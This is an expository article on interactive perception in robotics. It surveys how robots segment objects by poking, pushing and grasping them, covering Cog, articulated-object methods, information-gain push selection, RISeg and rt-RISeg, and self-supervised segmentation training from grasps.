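# Interactive perception and objects as independently manipulable units

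## Telling objects apart by looking and by acting

Interactive perception means exerting force on the environment to learn from what changes. A person does this by tugging at a door to check whether it is locked, and a robot does it by nudging a cup to see whether the saucer moves too. Roboticists use it to estimate weight, friction and how a hinge turns. They also use it for the more basic task of finding where one object ends and the next begins.

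*Grounding vision through experimental manipulation* (Fitzpatrick and Metta, 2003) uses a robot's view of a cube on a table to explain why it is hard to tell objects apart by looking. An edge of the cube happens to line up with an edge of the table, their colours are similar, and the pattern on the cube is easy to mistake for a boundary. Many of the rules of thumb that programs use to divide up images fail on this picture. People do better because they notice the shadow and small differences in surface texture. But even a practised observer could be wrong to call the cube a separate object, since someone may have glued it to the table. If the glue is hidden, a loose cube and a stuck one look the same even through a sharper camera, but pushing the cube shows whether it is loose. Fitzpatrick and Metta tried this on the humanoid robot Cog, which poked things with its arm and registered what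 moved.

### Masks, and who decides that a mask is right

Dividing an image into objects goes by the name of segmentation. A program takes in an image and returns segmentation masks, each of which is the set of image pixels assigned to one object. To score a mask, researchers compare it with a reference mask that they treat as true. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted mask $P$ and the true mask $T$ divided by the area the two cover together:

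$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|P \cup T|}$$

A perfect match scores 1. Suppose the cube covers 1,000 pixels and the program returns 1,000 pixels, 800 of them on the cube. Together the masks cover 1,200 pixels, so the IoU is 800/1,200, or about 0.67. A program that groups the whole cube with 9,000 pixels of tabletop scores 1,000/10,000, or 0.1.

Segmentation models are now very capable. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe a model from Meta that takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and returns a mask for every match in an image or a short video. Its training data include 52 million masks that people and AI checkers vetted, and it needs 30 milliseconds for an image with more than a hundred detected objects. (Meta has since updated it to SAM 3.1.)

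Such a model learns where people draw outlines, and people do not always agree. Carion and colleagues give the example of the word "mirror", which may or may not include the frame. They had three experts annotate the test images and changed the scoring so that more than one reading can count as correct. This is a reasonable way to handle an ambiguous word, but it does not help with the cube. The loose cube and the glued cube produce the same pixels, so the model returns the same mask for both, and the IoU depends entirely on which outline someone has already labeled correct.

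Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *rt-RISeg* that methods using a single still image treat segmentation as grouping pixels in two dimensions, whereas objects are three-dimensional and move in characteristic ways when handled. Their robot pushes objects in cluttered scenes and segments them without a trained segmentation model. They report average accuracy 27.5% above the best still-image methods they compared it with. Those methods are older than SAM 3, so the figure shows what motion adds but not how pushing compares with the best current model.

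### Things that move together

A program that uses motion to tell objects apart first needs optical flow, the estimated movement of each image point between two frames. When the camera itself moves, as it does on a robot's wrist, the flow combines the camera's movement with movement in the scene. Qian and colleagues use depth measurements and the robot's joint angles to calculate how each point would shift in the image if only the camera had moved. They subtract this expected flow from the observed flow, which leaves the flow caused by movement in the scene.

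The next step relies on common fate, the principle that things which move together are grouped together. Gestalt psychologists, who studied how perception organises a scene into wholes, formulated it in the early twentieth century. "Together" needs some care here. Turn a book on a table and its four corners travel in four different directions, yet it is one book. For a rigid body, the velocity of the point at position $p$ is

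$$v(p) = v_0 + \omega \times p,$$

where $\omega$ describes the rotation and $v_0$ is the velocity the body would have at the origin if it extended that far. The corners differ in $v(p)$ but share the pair $(\omega, v_0)$, which engineers call the spatial twist. Qian and colleagues estimate this pair from small triplets of moving pixels and group the triplets for which it comes out the same.

Human vision seems to lean on motion as well. The psychologist Spelke (1990), in *Principles of Object Perception*, drew four principles from her experiments with infants:

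- **Cohesion:** two surface points lie on the same object only if a path of connected surface points links them.
- **Boundedness:** two surface points lie on distinct objects only if no such path links them.
- **Rigidity:** perceivers take objects to move rigidly wherever the scene allows it, so two surfaces that make different rigid motions count as two bodies.
- **No action at a distance:** perceivers take separated objects to move independently wherever the scene allows it, so two surfaces that share one rigid motion, with no visible gap between them, count as connected.

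Researchers now call a connected, bounded body that moves as a whole a Spelke object. (Spelke (1994) later regrouped the principles under three names: cohesion, continuity and contact.)

Under these principles, the cube at rest is part of the table because the two are touching and nothing has moved. Once the cube slides, the points along its lower edge separate from their neighbours on the tabletop, and there are two objects. Spelke acknowledges that the four principles leave some boundaries undecided, such as the one between a horse and its rider, who touch and move together. She expected perceivers to fill such gaps by recognising familiar kinds of things. A perceiver could also find the boundary by pulling the rider off the horse.

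Kellman and Spelke (1983) offered two explanations for why people see surfaces that move together behind a screen as connected. People may see whichever arrangement is simplest, or they may know that objects rarely act on one another at a distance, so things that move together are probably joined. The second explanation treats common fate as the basis for an inference about causes. This inference can fail, as when two suitcases move together on a conveyor belt but are connected only by the belt.

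### Looking, moving the camera, applying force

Passive vision works with the images it is given. Active vision moves the camera or adjusts its zoom or focus to get better images. Interactive perception applies force to the scene.

Definitions of active and passive perception vary. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Active Visual Perception*, call a system active if it selects an action partly for the visual evidence it expects to gain. By this definition, a robot that shoves a box aside to see behind it is active, but one that collects new views merely because it is driving down a corridor is not. Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris (2020), in *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation*, call all perception passive unless the robot itself makes physical contact, however much it moves its camera. Fitzpatrick and Metta remark that people often equate active vision with moving cameras. This narrower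 use is convenient because the use of force then distinguishes interactive perception from active vision.

Moving the camera brings hidden surfaces into view and gives a closer look at distant ones. But in a cluttered scene, as Li and colleagues note, every viewpoint the robot can reach without a collision may still be blocked, and some properties become observable only after something has moved or touched the object. The most important of these for segmentation, described by Kroemer and colleagues, is whether two objects are rigidly connected or merely touching, which the robot has to act to test. Applying force takes time and energy, though, and a push can break the object or knock it somewhere harder to see.

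An old experiment by the psychologist James Gibson gives a sense of how large the gain is, at least for people. Subjects had to pick out a reference object from a set of irregular lumps. According to *Interactive Perception* (Bohg, Hausman and colleagues, 2016), they were right 49% of the time with a single still image, 72% when they watched the objects rotate, and 99% when they could touch and turn them by hand. The last condition added both touch and the freedom to choose how to turn the object, so the jump from 72% to 99% can't be attributed to either alone.

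Much later work draws on Bohg and colleagues' definition of interactive perception. They describe perception using a joint space, $S \times A \times t$, whose dimensions are the sensor data $S$, the parameters of the action $A$ (such as the direction and strength of a push) and time $t$. A still image occupies only $S$, and a video adds $t$. Active vision adds actions that change only the sensor, and interactive perception adds actions that exert force.

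One benefit of acting on objects is that it produces new signals. If two Lego blocks are stacked and fixed to a table, seeing them from more angles hardly helps a robot work out how many objects there are. When a hand lifts the top block, the motion makes the number clear.

The other benefit is that signals become easier to interpret, because the same action in the same surroundings produces much the same sensor data each time. Here Bohg and colleagues use the example of a ball of unknown weight. A robot that watches a stranger push the ball can separate it from the table but can say little about its weight, since a short roll may mean a heavy ball or a feeble push. Write $\theta$ for the weight, $s$ for the distance rolled and $a$ for the force of the push. The observer who does not know $a$ has to average over every push the stranger might have made,

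$$p(s \mid \theta) = \int p(s \mid a, \theta)\, p(a)\, da,$$

and this average is so spread out that many weights fit the observed roll about equally well. A robot that makes the push knows $a$ and can use the much narrower $p(s \mid a, \theta)$.

A push by anyone may therefore be enough to count objects, but estimating their weight requires knowing the force of the push. Bohg and colleagues accordingly count another agent's push as a forceful interaction, whereas Kroemer and colleagues would classify watching it as passive perception.

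### Why making something move is better evidence than seeing it move

The suitcases on the belt call for an idea from the theory of causation. An intervention is a change made to one part of a system from outside, so that its effects can be told from mere correlation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates it with a barometer. Falling air pressure lowers the reading and also brings the storm, so a low reading predicts a storm. But someone who moves the needle by hand does not change the weather. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where $do(x)$ means that an intervention has set the reading to $x$,

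$$P(\text{storm} \mid x) \neq P(\text{storm}), \qquad P(\text{storm} \mid do(x)) = P(\text{storm}).$$

Setting the needle cuts the link between the pressure and the reading. Whatever correlation came through that link disappears.

Two suitcases on a moving belt are related in the same way as a barometer reading and a storm. The belt moves both suitcases, just as air pressure affects both the reading and the storm. To someone who only watches, the suitcases move in perfect correlation. If that person drags one backwards, the other keeps moving with the belt, but if the two were strapped together, the second would be dragged back too.

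The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the conditions that the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock proposed for a good intervention, and they are easy to apply to a robot's push. The push must completely control the first suitcase's motion. It must affect the second suitcase only by moving the first, so the gripper can't brush both. Its timing must not depend on when the belt starts and stops, because the belt would then still influence when the first suitcase moves. Finally, the push must not change the other causes of the second suitcase's motion, so the robot can't lean on the belt's switch.

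Pushing can also make separate objects look like one. If a robot pushes one loose book into another, both slide together even though they aren't attached, whereas pulling the first book away leaves the second behind. Qian and colleagues' robot therefore rejects any push that would drive the target straight into its neighbours, because the objects would then move too similarly to tell apart.

A similar point holds for forces. Mabrok (2026), in *Open-World Law-to-Action*, studies simulated robots that open drawers, lids and taps, and proves that motion in one direction cannot separate a constant load from friction. Suppose a robot raises a lift and measures 7 newtons of resistance. That could be 5 newtons of weight and 2 of friction, or 7 of friction and no weight. If the robot then lowers the lift slowly and needs 3 newtons to hold it back, the load is half the sum of the two forces, 5 newtons,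 and the friction is half their difference, 2 newtons.

A push that moves nothing is harder to interpret, because the cube may be glued down or only too heavy for the arm. Mabrok proves a related result for drawers: touch alone cannot distinguish a permanently jammed drawer from one held shut by a part the robot has not yet noticed. His robot therefore looks again. A vision-language model, which interprets pictures and text together, guesses from an image which parts can move and what might lock them, and the robot then corrects these guesses by touch. In simulated kitchens, the robot completed 80% of tasks when it started from such guesses and 98% when it knew every part beforehand. In mixed scenes, letting it look a second time raised its successes from 284 to 329 out of 366.

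The glued cube raises two questions. The first is how a robot, or a program that learns from robots or from video, can find objects from what happens when something acts on them. The second is what kind of thing it has then found. A child who pushes the glued cube will find that the cube and table stay together, but a carpenter with a chisel can separate them. The two have different action sets, where an agent's action set is all the interventions it can carry out with its body, strength and tools. If objects are whatever an agent can move separately, the cube and table are one object for the child and two for the carpenter.

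One could define separability independently of what a particular arm can do, but then it is not obvious why the cube should count as one object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that an intervention has no essential connection with human action, and on some accounts it need not even be physically possible. The cube would then be as separable for the child as for the carpenter, but so would each of its corners, which a saw could cut off.

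## How a robot finds an object's boundary by pushing it

When the robot Cog poked a cube, its camera recorded the motion of the arm, the arm's shadow, the cube, and sometimes a person or a chair in the background. To find the cube's outline, the robot had to identify which motion was the cube's. Fitzpatrick and Metta wanted it to do this without prior information about what the arm or the cube looked like.

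### How Cog poked things

Cog first learned which part of the image was its own arm. It waved the arm back and forth while a program measured optical flow in a coarse grid of 16 by 16 cells, fifteen times a second. The relation between a joint's movement and the resulting flow is complicated, but the flow on the arm changes sign when the arm reverses direction, so a cell whose flow flips at every reversal probably shows the arm. Cog set the timing of the reversals, so other movement in the room could match it only by chance. Cog repeated the reversal several times to make such a coincidence unlikely. If a passer-by's movement had an even chance of flipping at the right moment, it would match ten reversals in a row only about once in a thousand tries. Fitzpatrick and Metta remark that an engineer could fit Cog with a different arm and stand nearby waving the old one, and the test would still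 identify the new arm.

Waving before every reach would be slow, so Cog spent about twenty minutes learning to predict the arm's position in the image from the joint angles of its head and arm.

A robot that cannot yet divide a scene into objects still needs something to aim at. *First contact*, a chapter of Fitzpatrick's thesis, explains that Cog aimed at any reachable patch that stood out by its colour, motion or depth. On the cube, this might be only the small square printed on one face, which is enough information for a poke but not for a grasp. The method also worked on an unexpected object. When a teenager visiting the laboratory put his baseball cap on Cog's table, Cog poked it and segmented it correctly.

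During the poke, Cog kept its camera still and pointed at the target. For each pixel, a program tracked the usual colour and how much it varied over the last ten frames, a third of a second, and flagged any unusually large change. While the arm swung in, the flagged region moved with it. When the arm hit the cube, the flagged region suddenly spread much further than the arm could have moved between two frames, and the program treated this as the moment of impact. Cog could have detected the impact by touch or from the forces in its joints, but Fitzpatrick and Metta used sight so that the same program would also work when a person did the poking.

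Only the arm is moving just before the impact, while both the arm and the cube are moving just after it. The program shifted the earlier motion to account for the arm's travel, then subtracted it from the later motion. Most of what remained belonged to the cube. If the impact came right before a frame, the cube had hardly moved yet, so the program combined that frame with the next one.

The remaining motion is patchy. When a plain yellow cube slides across a yellow table, the pixels in the middle of the cube hardly change, because one patch of yellow replaces another. Only the edges show up. To fill in the rest, Fitzpatrick and Metta used a maximum-flow algorithm. It treats the image as a network of pipes in which each pixel connects to its neighbours and to two terminals, one for "object" and one for "background". Stronger evidence that a pixel belongs to the object means a wider pipe to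 the object terminal. The algorithm then finds the cheapest set of pipes to cut so that nothing can flow between the terminals, and the pixels still joined to the object terminal form the mask. (The name comes from a theorem that the cheapest cut equals the largest flow the network can carry.)

The penalty for cutting the pipes between neighbouring pixels grows with the length of the mask's outline, so the algorithm favours compact shapes. Suppose motion is visible only along two parallel edges of the cube, each of length $w$, with a gap $h$ between them. Two separate thin masks have a total outline of at least $4w$, while one mask that covers both edges and the space between has an outline of $2w + 2h$, which is shorter whenever $h < w$. With edges 40 pixels long and 25 pixels apart, the outline is at least 160 pixels for two masks and 130 for one, so the algorithm fills in the face of the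 cube. The program also connected every pixel that had moved before the impact strongly to the background terminal, to keep the mask from growing along the arm.

This last precaution sometimes failed. Fitzpatrick and Metta show masks from a long series of pokes at one toy cube, and the most common fault is that the mask includes part of the arm. They give no error rate, but *First contact* reports an indirect check. The robot repeatedly poked a cube, a toy car, a bottle and a ball, and a simple classifier tried to identify the object from only the area of each mask and a measure of how elongated it was. It named the right object 89.8% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. The masks of a given object must therefore have been similar from poke to poke, although they tended to be slightly smaller than outlines drawn by hand.

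Fitzpatrick and Metta also tested whether Cog could use what it had learned from poking. Over about 100 pokes at the same kinds of objects, it recorded the direction each one rolled. A toy car, for example, rolls along its length. Cog then had to make a known object roll by choosing among four pokes, such as a tap from the side or a backward slap. In 100 trials it made 15 mistakes, 12 because it controlled its arm imprecisely and 3 because it misjudged the object's position or orientation. The test didn't measure segmentation, since Cog found the objects by their colours.

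### What counts as an object for Cog

Fitzpatrick and Metta propose defining an object operationally, by a test, as "a mass that moves together when disturbed". They argue that the boundary this test finds is exactly the one a robot needs to handle things. They also consider it an advantage that poking a puddle or a big tangle of cable gives a confusing result, because people are also unsure how many objects a tangle contains.

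The definition does not always match how people name things. Hermans, Rehg and Bobick (2012) describe a basket full of apples on a kitchen table. A program that recognises objects by sight might pick out each apple, but a robot that only needs to push the basket aside can treat the basket and apples as one unit, as long as the fruit stays inside. If the robot tips the basket over, the same test returns a dozen objects. Fitzpatrick and Metta accept this kind of result because they think an object's boundary may depend on the task.

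If something is too large or heavy to move, Cog's arm stops and the robot gets no mask. Fitzpatrick and Metta write that such things are of little interest "except in their role as obstacles", because the robot cannot manipulate them. An earlier version of the work, Metta and Fitzpatrick's *Better Vision Through Manipulation* (2002), goes further and says the robot can ignore them. Cog would thus treat the glued cube like a wall, which is sensible for a robot deciding what to pick up.

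### Rigid bodies, hinges and drawers

Cog's program separates one moving thing from everything else. If a poke moves two things, it needs a further test to tell them apart. The usual one is to check whether small patches of surface keep the same relative pose, where a patch's pose is its position and orientation. Write $T_i(t)$ for the pose of patch $i$ at time $t$ as a matrix. Two patches pass the test if

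$$T_i(t)^{-1}\, T_j(t) = T_i(0)^{-1}\, T_j(0)$$

throughout the push, which means that patch $j$ stays put as seen from patch $i$. If they fail, they do not belong to one rigid body. If they pass, they may belong to one, or they may be separate things that happened to move alike.

*Manipulating Articulated Objects With Interactive Perception* (Katz and Brock, 2008) uses a simpler form of the test that needs only points. Two points on a rigid body stay the same distance apart. On a pair of scissors, two points on different blades, each 10 centimetres from the pivot, are about 3.5 centimetres apart when the blades are open at 20 degrees and 10 centimetres apart at 60 degrees. Two points on the same blade stay the same distance apart however far the scissors open.

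Their program tracks 500 distinctive points in the video while the robot pushes the object. It then draws a graph that links two points if the distance between them stayed nearly constant throughout. Each rigid body forms a densely linked cluster. The program splits the graph where it has to cut the fewest links, and stops when a further split would cut more than half of the links. The tracker loses about half of the points during the push, and about half of the rest are unreliable. The unreliable points drift randomly, so they end up alone or in tiny clusters, and the program discards any cluster of three points or fewer.

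The same data show how the bodies connect. A point close to the pivot of the scissors keeps its distance to both blades, so it belongs to two clusters at once, which indicates a hinge. To check for a sliding joint, as in a drawer, the program works out how the cabinet moved between two moments and predicts where the drawer would be if the two were one rigid body. If the drawer is there, there is no evidence of a joint. If it has shifted in a straight line from that place without turning, the program infers a sliding joint. If the relative motion fits neither a hinge nor a slide, the program treats the bodies as unconnected.

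Katz and Brock tested this on scissors, shears, pliers, a stapler and a wooden toy with two hinges and one slide. The robot handled each at least 30 times from different starting positions, and the program found the correct structure every time from the images of a cheap webcam. The robot could then use the result, for example to open the scissors to a right angle. But the conditions were favourable. Each object lay flat and moved only in the plane of the table, there was no clutter around it, and the robot repeated a push that the researchers had recorded beforehand. *Interactive Segmentation, Tracking, and Kinematic Modeling of Unknown 3D Articulated Objects* (Katz, Kazemi and colleagues, 2013) extended the approach to movement in three dimensions. This version needs only a little motion, but the object's surface must have enough texture for the camera to track.

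Two unconnected things can also move as if a joint linked them. Katz and Brock's program would then report a joint that does not exist, and only a further push could correct the error. Bohg and colleagues give the example of stacked Lego blocks. Someone who watches a person lift the top block sees it rise in a straight line and may wrongly infer a sliding joint. A robot that lifts the block senses it resist and then come free.

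Scissors also show that the rigid-motion test need not settle how many objects there are. The test separates the two blades, but the joint between them is a reason to count the scissors as one object. A partition is a division of a scene into units that do not overlap and leave nothing out. The partition into blades is finer than the partition into tools because it only splits the tools further. A robot needs the coarser partition to carry the scissors and the finer one to cut with them.

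Cloth is harder to segment because when a robot pulls one corner of a towel, that corner moves first, folds form, and the far end may stay where it was. The distances between most points change, so the test splits the towel into many small pieces, which differ with every pull. The test can't identify a joint either, because the towel can bend almost anywhere. In a liquid, even neighbouring points drift apart, so there may be no lasting clusters. A looser test that checks only whether two parts both moved can handle a towel that slides as a bundle, but it can't distinguish the bundle from two books that slide side by side.

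### Choosing the next push

A single push in a cluttered scene usually leaves some boundaries undecided. Kenney, Buckley and Brock (2009) had a robot push objects in such a scene and used the motion to identify and track them. They argue that motion gives the segmentation most relevant to handling objects, "a segmentation of rigidly connected physical bodies". Their method improves as it accumulates evidence from successive movements. But Bohg and colleagues list it, along with Cog's, among the methods in which the robot does not choose its actions. Hermans and colleagues instead had their robot look for possible boundaries in the image, then choose pushes to test them.

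To compare possible pushes, one can ask how much each is expected to reduce the robot's uncertainty. Suppose two touching segments are equally likely to be one object or two. If they are one object, a certain push will make them appear to move together with probability 0.95, the remainder being tracking errors. If they are two, the first will drag the second along with probability 0.3. When the robot sees them move together, Bayes' rule gives

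$$P(\text{one} \mid \text{together}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.76,$$

and when it sees them move apart,

$$P(\text{one} \mid \text{apart}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.7} \approx 0.07.$$

Moving apart is the stronger evidence, since separate objects often move together but a single rigid object seldom seems to come apart.

Uncertainty is measured in bits by the entropy, which for a belief $p$ is

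$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

At even odds the entropy is 1 bit. It falls to 0.80 bits if the segments move together and to 0.35 bits if they move apart. The first outcome has probability 0.625 and the second 0.375, so the expected remaining entropy is $0.625 \times 0.80 + 0.375 \times 0.35 \approx 0.63$ bits. The expected information gain is therefore about 0.37 bits.

Pushing from the side, if the robot can do so, raises the expected gain to 0.62 bits, because if the segments are separate objects, the first would slide past the second with only a 0.1 probability of dragging it along. If the robot is already 95% sure that the segments are one object, the original push has an expected gain of only 0.09 bits, and the robot should do something else.

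Van Hoof, Kroemer and Peters (2014), in *Probabilistic Segmentation and Targeted Exploration of Objects in Cluttered Environments*, apply this reasoning to a whole scene. Their program covers the visible surfaces with overlapping patches of 6 centimetres' radius, and a possible segmentation assigns each patch to an object. There are far too many segmentations to check one by one, since even ten patches allow 115,975. The program instead draws random samples from the probability distribution over segmentations. After each push, segmentations that explain the observed movement become more probable and turn up more often in the sample. To choose a push $a$, the program estimates

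$$I(s; o \mid a, D) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(s \mid o, a, D)\,\|\,p(s \mid D)\big)\big],$$

where $s$ is the segmentation, $o$ the outcome of the push and $D$ the data so far. The term $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new distribution over segmentations departs from the old one. For two segments, this formula gives the same 0.37 bits as the calculation above.

The program records only whether each patch moved, without asking whether the patches moved rigidly. This allowed van Hoof and colleagues to include a cloth bundle, a flexible basket and a toy train among their twelve objects. In the first experiment, the robot made fifteen random pushes in each of fifteen scenes with four objects. They scored the result by comparing the set $P$ of patch pairs that the program assigned to the same object with the set $Q$ that a person had assigned to the same object:

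$$B = \frac{|P \cap Q|}{\sqrt{|P|\,|Q|}}.$$

The probabilistic method averaged 0.86, where 1 is a perfect score. A simpler rule, which joins two patches if they have moved together more often than apart, averaged 0.80. A strict rigid-motion rule averaged only 0.52, which Van Hoof and colleagues attribute to tracking errors. Some of the gap may also come from the objects, because even with perfect tracking a strict rule would split a train that bends between its carriages.

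Katz and Brock, whose method had a perfect record, filmed one object continuously from above, whereas van Hoof and colleagues had a camera on the moving arm and compared images from before and after each push. Among patches that moved at least once, the tracker lost about 11% for more than half of the fifteen pushes. A method that weighs all the evidence can often recover from such errors, unlike a rule that separates two patches after a single mismatch.

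A second experiment compared two ways of choosing pushes. Each scene had five objects, two of them out of reach for the first ten pushes. The researchers then moved these two within reach and allowed five more pushes. A robot that pushed at random kept returning to the familiar objects, which tended to be closer to it. A robot that chose pushes to maximise information gain concentrated on the new objects and learned the segmentation faster. Van Hoof and colleagues note that random pushing does fairly well when every object is equally easy to reach.

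Their model gives every object the robot has not pushed the same chance of moving, whether it touches the pushed object or stands at the other end of the table. This simplification matters in clutter. If one book drags its neighbour along three times in a row, the model is likely to count this as three separate pieces of evidence that the books are one object. Pushing from another side would be a better check than repeating the same push.

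*Bootstrapping Robotic Ecological Perception from a Limited Set of Hypotheses* (Le Goff, Mukhtar and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that learns which parts of a scene can move. Most earlier methods assume that objects lie on a flat surface, so that a program can find the table and remove it from the image. Le Goff and colleagues drop this assumption. Their robot trains a classifier to label each region of the scene as movable or not, and pushes where the label is most uncertain. A movable region in the resulting map may be a single object, part of one or a whole group, so another method has to find the object boundaries.

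### Small pushes in crowded scenes

*RISeg* (Qian, Lu and colleagues, 2024) limits each push to 2 centimetres to avoid knocking over objects such as wine glasses. After such a short push, the objects are usually still touching, and the images before and after look almost the same. The evidence of the objects' boundaries is therefore in the motion between the two images.

RISeg starts from the masks of MSMFormer, a neural network trained to segment unfamiliar objects in colour and depth images. It also uses the network's confidence that each pixel belongs to an object. RISeg looks for two high-confidence places at most 10 centimetres apart, with a low-confidence patch on or near the line between them. These may be two objects that the network has merged. The robot pushes one of them at right angles to that line, so that it slides past its neighbour instead of into it. This is the sideways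 push from the example above, but RISeg chooses it by a fixed rule and does not calculate the information gain. RISeg then groups patches that share a spatial twist and uses the groups to correct the masks.

The researchers set up 23 scenes, each with 4 to 6 pieces of toy food close together and often touching. They chose toys of similar shape and colour to make the task hard for methods that rely on appearance. The robot made two or three pushes per scene. An object counted as correctly segmented if its F-measure was at least 75%, where

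$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

$P$ is the share of the predicted mask that lies on the object, and $R$ is the share of the object that the mask covers. For a single mask, this threshold is the same as an IoU of at least 0.6.

Before any push, fewer than 20% of the objects were segmented correctly. After the pushes, RISeg segmented 80.7% correctly, and MSMFormer, applied to images of the same rearranged scenes, segmented 52.5%. The difference of 28.2 percentage points understates the effect of the pushes, because they also helped MSMFormer by moving some objects apart. The average F-measure rose from 52.3% before any push to 70.5% after the second push for MSMFormer, which used only the new arrangement, and to 83.3% for RISeg, which also used the motion.

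RISeg depends on a trained network for its initial segmentation. Qian and colleagues' later system, rt-RISeg, drops this network but still uses a trained one to estimate optical flow. It uses depth to find everything above the tabletop, removes what it has already segmented and divides the rest into clusters. It then looks for a point on a cluster's edge where the gripper fits and where a 2-centimetre push towards the centre would make at most 30% of the cluster overlap its surroundings. It updates the segmentation masks during the push.

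The test used 20 scenes with 4 to 6 toy foods and patterned animals, again chosen to be difficult, and three to five pushes per scene. The baselines were MSMFormer and SAM, the Segment Anything Model that Meta released in 2023 and has since replaced. The table gives the masks' average F-measure after each push, in percent. The last column gives the results when the researchers supplied rt-RISeg's masks to SAM as hints about object locations.

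| Pushes made | MSMFormer | SAM | rt-RISeg | rt-RISeg with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 48.9 | 55.2 | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| 2 | 49.6 | 57.8 | 48.4 | 51.6 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 55.0 | 60.6 | 65.2 |
| 4 | 48.2 | 58.6 | 70.1 | 74.1 |
| 5 | 59.0 | 54.1 | 75.4 | 79.5 |

rt-RISeg segments only what has moved, so it starts with no objects segmented, but it overtakes both baselines at the third push. Of the baselines, MSMFormer tends to merge neighbouring objects, while SAM tends to split single objects along their surface patterns. By the same 75% threshold as before, rt-RISeg ended with 75.1% of objects correct, compared with 45% to 50% for the baselines. This result can't be compared directly with RISeg's 80.7% because the scenes and the number of pushes differ.

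The remaining errors are largely at the edges. rt-RISeg found a mask for about 90% of the objects, but many of the masks had ragged outlines. Its score on an F-measure that covers only the boundaries was 51.8% after five pushes, and 74.9% with SAM added. The push shows which patches belong together, and a model trained on images can then trace the outline more exactly than rt-RISeg can from the motion.

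Even a 2-centimetre push takes time, and few people would want a kitchen robot to nudge every cup before picking it up. *First contact* proposes poking only when vision cannot resolve a scene. It also suggests training the robot on the masks from earlier pokes, so that it learns to segment similar objects without touching them.

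## Training a vision model on a robot's own grasps and pushes

In *Learning Instance Segmentation by Interaction* (2018), Pathak, Shentu and colleagues trained a neural network on masks that a robot had produced itself. The robot made more than 50,000 attempts to pick things up.

### Grasping as a test of a guess

The arm worked over a wooden surface that held 4 to 8 objects at a time, drawn from a set of 36. Each attempt went as follows:

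1. The network proposes masks for the objects it finds in the camera image.
2. The robot chooses one mask at random and tries to grip whatever is at its centre, across the narrow side.
3. If the gripper closes on something, the robot lifts it and drops it at a random spot.
4. A program subtracts the image taken before the grasp from one taken after the lift. If a connected patch of more than 1,000 pixels near the grasp point has changed, that patch becomes a training mask. Otherwise the location becomes a training example of background.

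The network trains on the new examples at regular intervals, so its later guesses improve. Putting the object down changes the image again, which gives a second example from the same attempt.

Pathak and colleagues began training the network on masks that a program had extracted from recordings of another robot pushing objects, because an untrained network would guess at random and the robot would mostly grasp at bare wood. After every 25 attempts, the arm swept the objects towards the middle to shuffle them. At about three attempts a minute, 50,000 attempts take about 280 hours.

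The resulting masks are poor. A failed grasp may only nudge an object, which leaves a sliver of changed pixels. A successful grasp may drag a neighbour along, so that the mask covers both objects, and a shadow can add a patch where nothing moved. Ordinary training penalises the network for every pixel that differs from the mask, which pushes it to reproduce these faults.

Pathak and colleagues replaced this penalty with what they call the robust set loss, which asks only for enough overlap with the noisy mask. Write $M$ for the noisy mask and $q_i(x_i)$ for the probability that the network assigns to label $x_i$ (object or background) at pixel $i$. Leaving aside a term that lets the constraint bend, training first looks for the mask $\hat{X}$ that solves

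$$\min_{\hat{X}} \; -\sum_i \log q_i(\hat{x}_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{IoU}(\hat{X}, M) \geq b.$$

$\hat{X}$ is the mask closest to the network's prediction among those that overlap $M$ by at least $b$. The network then trains on $\hat{X}$ instead of $M$.

Suppose a cup covers 1,000 pixels and the noisy mask also includes 400 pixels of a spoon. If the network predicts exactly the cup, the IoU is 1,000/1,400, or 0.71. With $b$ set at 0.7, this prediction passes, so the loss doesn't push the network to add the spoon. If the network predicts only half the cup, the IoU is 0.36 and the target has to grow, starting with the pixels of $M$ that the network considers most likely to be object, which are more often cup than spoon. Pathak and colleagues reason that the network can learn a pattern common to many examples, which is probably the object, more easily than mask errors that vary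 from one example to the next.

They tested the network on 200 images with new objects and backgrounds. They measured average precision (AP), which is high when a program finds most of the objects and proposes few false ones. A proposed mask counts as correct if its IoU with the true mask reaches a set threshold. They compared the network with DeepMask, which was trained on over 700,000 masks that people had drawn on photographs from the web.

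| Network | Source of the masks | AP at IoU 0.3 | AP at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues, ordinary loss | robot | 41.1 | 16.0 |
| Pathak and colleagues, robust set loss | robot | 45.9 | 22.5 |
| DeepMask | people | 44.5 | 34.3 |
| DeepMask, tuned | people | 61.8 | 47.3 |

The tuning mainly removed duplicate masks and masks too large to be a single object. At the lower IoU threshold of 0.3, the robot's network and the untuned DeepMask are about level, since the gap of 1.4 points is smaller than the variation between training runs. The robot's network also had the advantage of being trained with the same cameras and kind of scene. At the higher threshold of 0.5, the robot's network is well behind DeepMask. A mask that covers a 1,000-pixel cup and 1,200 pixels of its neighbour has an IoU of 0.45, so it passes at 0.3 and fails at 0.5.

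Pathak and colleagues blame the imperfect training masks for this gap. Because the score was still rising after 50,000 attempts, they expect more data to close it.

### Subtracting one scene from another

Grasps can also teach a network to recognise individual objects without any masks. Jang, Devin and colleagues (2018), in *Grasp2Vec*, had robots pick objects out of a bin and took three pictures each time, of the bin before the grasp, the bin after it and the object in the gripper. They trained one network, $\phi_s$, to turn a picture of the bin into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that summarises the picture. A second network, $\phi_o$, did the same for the picture of the held object. The training aimed at

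$$\phi_s(\text{before}) - \phi_s(\text{after}) \approx \phi_o(\text{object}).$$

In a simplified example, a bin with a mug, a sponge and a spoon might have the embedding $(1, 1, 1)$, and the bin without the mug $(0, 1, 1)$. The difference, $(1, 0, 0)$, should be the embedding of the mug. The real embeddings have 1,024 numbers, and nobody decides in advance what each one stands for. A network that turned every picture into zeros would satisfy the equation, so the training also pushes each difference away from the embeddings of other objects.

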